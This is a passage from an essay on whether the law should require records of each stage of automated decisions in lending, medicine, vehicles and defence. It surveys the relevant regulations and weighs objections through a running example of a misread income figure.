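|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law, applied since May 2021 | Reliable software; none of the four directly |
| Annex 22 to the EU's rules on making medicines | Draft put out for comment in July 2025 | Explanations during testing; records of human review |
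| US Regulation B on lending | Law | Explanation of refusals; stored case information |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Supervisory guideline, effective 1 May 2027 | Records about models |
| FSB's 12 sound practices for AI in finance | Proposed in June 2026, not binding | Governance and oversight by the firm |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | Record of events |
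| US Department of Defense AI principles and Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy, from 2020 and 2023 | Auditable design; human judgment |

**Medicine.** The Medical Device Regulation requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance". Its detailed traceability rules cover tracking a device from the manufacturer to the hospital, so they would not require a hospital to keep the tissue map behind an eye patient's referral. Article 12 of the AI Act will require event logs for many AI devices from August 2028. However, the July amendment lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where a product law protects people equally well.

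Outside the EU, the demands are weaker. In *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) searched for rules and guidance on diagnostic imaging in spring 2025 and found that EU law makes traceability compulsory throughout a system's life, while international bodies only recommend it. Those recommendations concern the stages of developing a system rather than the stages of a diagnosis.

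The draft of Annex 22, for medicine factories, is more exact. It covers models that always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes language models from critical tasks. While testing a model, a company has to record which features of the data led to a result such as a rejected batch, using Shapley values or heat maps where suitable. The company should also log the model's confidence in each result. If the company has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision with its help, the company must keep records of the human review. These requirements would produce far more evidence than a list of events. But the stored explanations come from the tests and concern one model, so they would not help to trace a particular batch through several stages.

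**Banking and insurance.** Regulation B, which implements a 1974 US law against lending discrimination, comes close to requiring a stage record. A lender must tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal. For consumer loans, it must also keep the application and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" for 25 months. An American bank whose scoring model used a recorded income of 310 would apparently have to keep that figure. But the rule requires lenders only to preserve recorded information, not to record it, so a pipeline that passed the 310 along and immediately discarded it might comply.

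In Guideline E-23, Canada's financial supervisor expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and document and monitor each model from design to retirement. Friesen (2026) wrote in July, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that Canadian firms had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. That suggests more than the guideline demands. Good documents about a scoring model would show how it generally works and who approved it, but not necessarily what income the model received for a particular applicant.

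UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. These cars must record when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a serious failure. Each entry must include the time and, where relevant, the reason, and the data must identify the software version. UN Regulation 160 separately requires a crash recorder for values such as speed and braking in the last seconds before an impact.

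These records show whether the driver or the system was in control, which matters a great deal for liability. However, neither regulation requires a record of the perception stage's output. With only these records after the crash in Tempe, investigators would have known the car's speed and when the operator took the wheel. They needed Uber's own data to learn that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarding her earlier positions.

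The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Department of Defense made "traceable" one of its five principles for AI in 2020, but defined it to mean that staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that methods, data sources and design documents are auditable. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither US text requires a record of the steps a system took to select a particular target. More detailed rules may exist in classified or technical documents for individual weapons.

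### When another company holds the records

Even a strict rule may bind a company that doesn't have the records it needs to comply. Suppose the bank rents its document reader from one firm and its scoring model from another, and both run on a cloud company's servers. Under Article 86 the applicant asks the bank for an explanation, but the reader's version and settings are in the supplier's files. In a November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot argues that EU law is getting better at determining who bears the legal duty, but that the organization that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but they may not log the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the result.

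Under the AI Act, providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a bank deploys a supplier's AI system, a log on the supplier's server may be outside the bank's control, and the Act gives the bank no express right to demand it for one customer's case. However, a provider must show a national authority the logs that the provider controls.

Article 25 partly fills the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A bank that only uses a finished credit-scoring system can't rely on this article directly. If the bank assembles the system itself and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes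 the provider and can rely on the article, but it also takes on the provider's other duties.

Other European laws help with parts of the problem:

- Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes payslips on the bank's behalf must have a contract obliging it to help the bank answer customers' requests for their data. This could produce the 310, if the supplier kept it.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for critical or important functions to give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit.
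- The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, property damage or lost data. It would help someone hit by a driverless car, not someone refused a loan.

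In its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. The customer can then demand an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. This right helps less when several models contribute and none is decisive, or when an error arises as data passes between two companies. If the reader's supplier sent 3,100 and the scoring firm received 310, each could truthfully explain its own part, and the applicant would still not know what went wrong.

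A contract can cover such cases if the bank negotiates the terms in advance. It could require each supplier to attach a run identifier and the exact version to every result, to keep its records for as long as customers can complain, and to hand them over within a fixed number of days. The bank would also want notice before a version changes and access to the old version for replay. A large bank can probably get these terms more easily from a small supplier than from one of the few companies that offer the leading language models. An audit right is a weak substitute, because an inspector who arrives a year later can't examine logs that the supplier overwrote after a week.

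The bank can save whatever reaches its own computers without a supplier's permission. If the reader's result passes through the bank on its way to the scoring model, the bank can store the 310 next to the payslip. It depends on the supplier for everything else, including which version of the reader produced the figure.

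## Arguments for and against requiring stage records

Current rules mostly let a bank discard the 310 that its document reader produced. The argument for changing them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People must be able to challenge serious decisions about them and get errors corrected.
2. Challenge and correction depend on knowing where an error arose.
3. The result, an explanation of it and a human reviewer often fail to supply that knowledge.
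4. Stage records can supply it at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore the law should require stage records for serious decisions.

Most of the critics discussed here wrote about explaining AI systems rather than recording their stages, and some of their objections are much weaker when applied to recording.

### Average results and single cases

One could reject the first premise by arguing that thorough testing protects people better than a right to challenge single decisions. The usual examples come from medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for decades, although nobody is sure why it works. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer on the basis of a plausible theory, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that medical AI should need proof of its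 accuracy but not explanations of its decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes London's warning that putting explanation ahead of accuracy can harm patients whose diseases go undiagnosed.

For example, suppose a bank with 100,000 applications can choose between two systems. One keeps no records and gets 2% of decisions wrong, while the other records every stage but gets 3% wrong. If a fifth of the 3,000 people wronged by the second system complain successfully, 2,400 errors remain, compared with 2,000 for the first. The second system leaves fewer errors only if more than a third of those 3,000 people complain successfully.

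A bank rarely has to make this choice, because saving an intermediate result doesn't change the result. Building a readable stage into a model can reduce its accuracy, although the tissue map in the eye system did not measurably do so. Testing also depends on records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it had not recognized. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

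Medicine keeps records of individual cases alongside its trials. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of lithium, the hospital can discover the mistake from the medication chart without knowing how lithium works. The zero missing from the applicant's income is the same kind of error. London also wants hospitals to use a system only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. To check this, an inspector needs to know which version handled a case and what kind of input it received. The eye system, for example, made far more errors on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

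Buijsman objects that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final choice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. These results support testing the whole decision, including the person's part in it, but they don't show that explanations or stage records would improve it. Buijsman would still allow opaque AI in a supporting role, as long as people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

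Patients also have a say in some medical decisions. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses an imagined system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. A doctor who knows only that the system is accurate can't tell her why it ranks this treatment above the alternatives, so they can't weigh the options properly. Holm accepts that proven accuracy may be enough for other medical decisions. Stage records could show this patient which test results the system used, but probably not why a neural network ranked the operation first.

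### Opaque people and opaque machines

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard in strict transparency demands on AI, because people make serious decisions every day and nobody can trace the thoughts behind them. Judges and loan officers give reasons, but these may be rationalizations of decisions that had other causes, including biases they don't know they have. Appeals offer limited protection, since higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

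Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but object to requiring an account of a system's inner workings when nobody requires one of a human brain. They argue that explanations of AI should resemble good human reasons, for example by including how much each factor counted. They think how strict the standard is should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

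Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that the two kinds of opacity carry different risks. Human thought is hidden, but it works similarly from person to person and changes slowly, so people have learned what to expect from it. AI systems differ widely and change fast, and they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. They can also make mistakes that few people would make. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's software once mistaking the full moon for an orange traffic light. However, Hill offers no measurements, and the argument is stronger for new and powerful systems than for a document reader that drops a zero, an error a tired clerk might also make.

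*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that people and AI are equally opaque. It points out that people who state a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A program that writes an explanation of a model's decision doesn't make the model follow that reason next time.

A simpler reply to the double-standard objection is to hold people and machines to the same standard. A stage record does not have to show what happens inside a model or a loan officer's head. Organizations kept records of human decisions long before they had computers, and if a clerk had copied 3,100 onto a form as 310, the form would show the error. The objection is therefore weak against stage records that also cover the human stages, though it does work against demands to explain every artificial neuron.

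A harder objection to the second premise is that the bank could correct the decision without finding the error. An employee could decide the application again from the original payslip, and the applicant would get her loan. But if the bank ran the payslip through the same reader, it might get 310 again. Even a careful fresh decision would not help other applicants whose payslips the reader had misread. The bank can therefore sometimes correct one person's decision without knowing where the error arose, but it needs to know this to repair a recurring fault.

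### Decisions with no faulty stage

The third premise is only that results, explanations and reviewers are often inadequate, and the evidence on deference and persuasive explanations supports it. The exception is an expert who has the original material and enough time. Stage records add least for that kind of reviewer.

Some decisions are bad even though no error was made in reaching them. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of students the tool identified. Reports put the number of revocations at 1,400 in the first month and a half, and the students did not learn what evidence the government had against them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk uses this case to argue that the public needs a justification of the whole system, in terms it can understand and by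 standards set through politics. A trace might show a student which post the tool had flagged, but it would not settle whether a government should revoke visas on such grounds.

Pamuk also argues that technical transparency mainly empowers experts from private companies, because ordinary citizens can't interpret what it reveals. That is a fair criticism of publishing a model's architecture, but anyone can compare the recorded figure of 310 with a payslip. The bank's limit of 0.30 is more like Pamuk's example. A record shows the limit, but the bank still has to justify refusing people whose risk is 0.31.

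### Trade secrets

Storing stage records for loan decisions is cheap, and banks can reduce the privacy risk by restricting access and deleting old data. A supplier may worry more about its trade secrets, with good reason if its model is simple. Suppose a competitor obtains three records from the scoring model in the loan example.

| Customer | Monthly income (thousands of euros) | Missed payments | Log-odds of default |
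|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0 | 0.721 |
| B | 3.1 | 0 | −1.79 |
| C | 2.0 | 1 | −0.3 |

Customers A and B differ only in income, so the weight of income is (−1.79 − 0.721) / (3.1 − 0.31) = −0.9. Customer A's record then gives the constant, 0.721 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 1.0, and customer C's record gives the weight of a missed payment, −0.3 − 1.0 + 1.8 = 0.5. The competitor now has the entire formula. A large model has too many weights for this method, but a competitor with many records could train a model to imitate it.

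A duty to keep records doesn't have to include a duty to publish them. The applicant needs to see the 310, which is information about her and not a trade secret. A supplier could keep the weights and show them only to a regulator or a court, much as the Court of Justice provided in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Leaks would remain a risk, and one respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues feared that leaked data "could help our competitors". The records should therefore be well protected, but the risk of leaks is a weak reason to let a bank destroy evidence of its mistakes.

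### How a duty to record changes behaviour

People may work differently when they know that someone will examine the records. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture". The concept builds on Agre's 1993 idea that organizations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and that employees then adapt to the tracking. For example, some office workers who have to prove their attendance tap their card at the door and leave again. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. Similarly, if a bank checked whether its loan officers had opened the payslip, some might open it without reading it.

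Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems.

| What respondents reported | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping had changed their organization | 58 |
| It had changed the organization for the better | 50 |
| Employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| Employees had changed their behaviour | 22 |
| The organization had to record things it would prefer not to record | 16 |
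| The organization had found problems in its records | 16 |

Some changes in behaviour were what a regulator would want. One respondent wrote that employees had become "more careful" when recording orders and customer details. But others described staff who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In 47% of the answers, organizations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

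In the most worrying account, people made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also list ways employees may distort records, such as delaying an entry, describing an event favourably or falsifying it. The list is the researchers' own, although Brandes cites the survey as if respondents had described everything on it. The survey can't show how common false records are. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and the questions covered record-keeping in general, including customer data and financial details.

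Even one such case is a problem for the fourth premise, because a false record can send an investigator to the wrong stage. The risk is greatest where employees write the entries. A loan officer, unlike a document reader, has a performance target to protect and may type "checked payslip" whether or not she checked it. Hash chains would expose changes made before an audit, provided an outsider already held the earlier hash. A law could also forbid employers from using these records to rank staff, which would remove one motive for distorting them.

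### What affected people want

Public demand for checks on AI was high in one survey, though this may not settle whether the benefits of stage records justify these burdens. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 287 people in Romania, conducted between April 2025 and April 2026. About half were dental professionals and a quarter were lawyers or other legal professionals. The rest were forensic physicians and a mixed group of health administrators, patients and patient representatives. Overall, 87.8% said they would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify, and 90.8% wanted legal audits of AI algorithms.

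When asked what traceability should include, 78.4% of respondents chose clear responsibilities for the developer and the clinician, 73.5% chose information for patients, and 67.2% chose documentation of the training data. None of these is a record of the stages of a single diagnosis. People who strongly support "traceability" may therefore mean something quite different from stage records.

The survey was not representative. Nearly all respondents lived in cities, and the group that included patients made up only 15% of the sample. Mihut and colleagues asked about AI in general rather than a particular system. What people say they would trust may also differ from what they trust in practice, since participants in many trials followed wrong advice that they could have checked. Respondents also knew little about the alternatives. Their median familiarity with standards for testing AI was 2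 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The questions included no trade-offs, so the answers don't show how much accuracy, time or money people would give up for a verifiable recommendation. Even a well-informed majority could not decide the matter for everyone. If most of the bank's customers preferred a faster decision to a recorded one, the woman with the misread payslip would still have a claim to a correction.

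### Three forms the duty could take

These objections mostly concern which records to require and how to protect them, rather than whether to require any. A law could require full records of every stage of every decision, more detailed records for higher-stakes decisions, or detailed records only after an incident or complaint.

| Form of duty | Loan | Hospital diagnosis | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
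| Every stage, every time | Suitable | Suitable, with strict control of access | Too much data to keep |
| Detail scaled to the stakes | Suitable if every loan counts as serious | Risky if the result sets the level | Risky if only sudden manoeuvres count |
| Detail after an incident or complaint | Too late for the 310 | Often years too late | Suitable if the car records continuously |

Recording everything makes sense in the loan example because the bank can't tell in advance which refusals rest on a misread payslip. Hospitals have a similar problem. If software reads a scan and recommends no treatment, and doctors find a tumour three years later, they will want to know whether the software missed the tumour or marked it and a later rule dismissed it.

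Storing every stage is much less practical for a car. A car that updates its planned path ten times a second makes 288,000 plans in an eight-hour day. At 5 to 20 kilobytes per full record, the planning stage alone would produce 1.4 to 5.8 gigabytes, without any camera images, and hardly anyone would ever look at most of that data.

One compromise is to require more detailed records when the stakes are higher, which fits the view of Zerilli and colleagues that standards should follow the stakes. The law should set the level of detail by the type of decision, such as lending or diagnosis, before anyone knows the result. The compromise fails if the system's own result determines the stakes. A hospital that recorded urgent referrals in full and "no treatment" only briefly would lose its best evidence about missed diseases. The car in Tempe didn't brake hard, so it would have stored very little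 if it had stored details only during hard braking.

Waiting for a complaint before recording information works in some cases, but not for the results of the stages. Brandes notes that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but people can't distinguish it from a rationalization. US courts allow a government agency to elaborate later on its original reasons but not to add new ones. A law on AI could make a similar distinction. The bank could wait for a complaint before calculating how much each input contributed to the score, if it had kept the inputs and the model. It could not safely wait to save the 310, because by then a newer reader might correctly output 3,100, and the refusal would make no sense. The applicant also might never complain if the letter gave her a plausible reason.

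A car with limited storage can still record continuously by overwriting its oldest data, keeping only the last few minutes, and saving them permanently after a crash or an emergency manoeuvre. If it must act within a second, it can brake first and save the record afterwards. However, this method loses the records of faults that happen to do no harm, such as when the software forgets a pedestrian's earlier positions but she steps back in time.

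Saving some trips at random would catch part of these. If a fault occurs in one trip in 500, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen trips include at least one example is

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Engineers would still have to look for the fault in those trips, and a law that required only storage would not make them do it.
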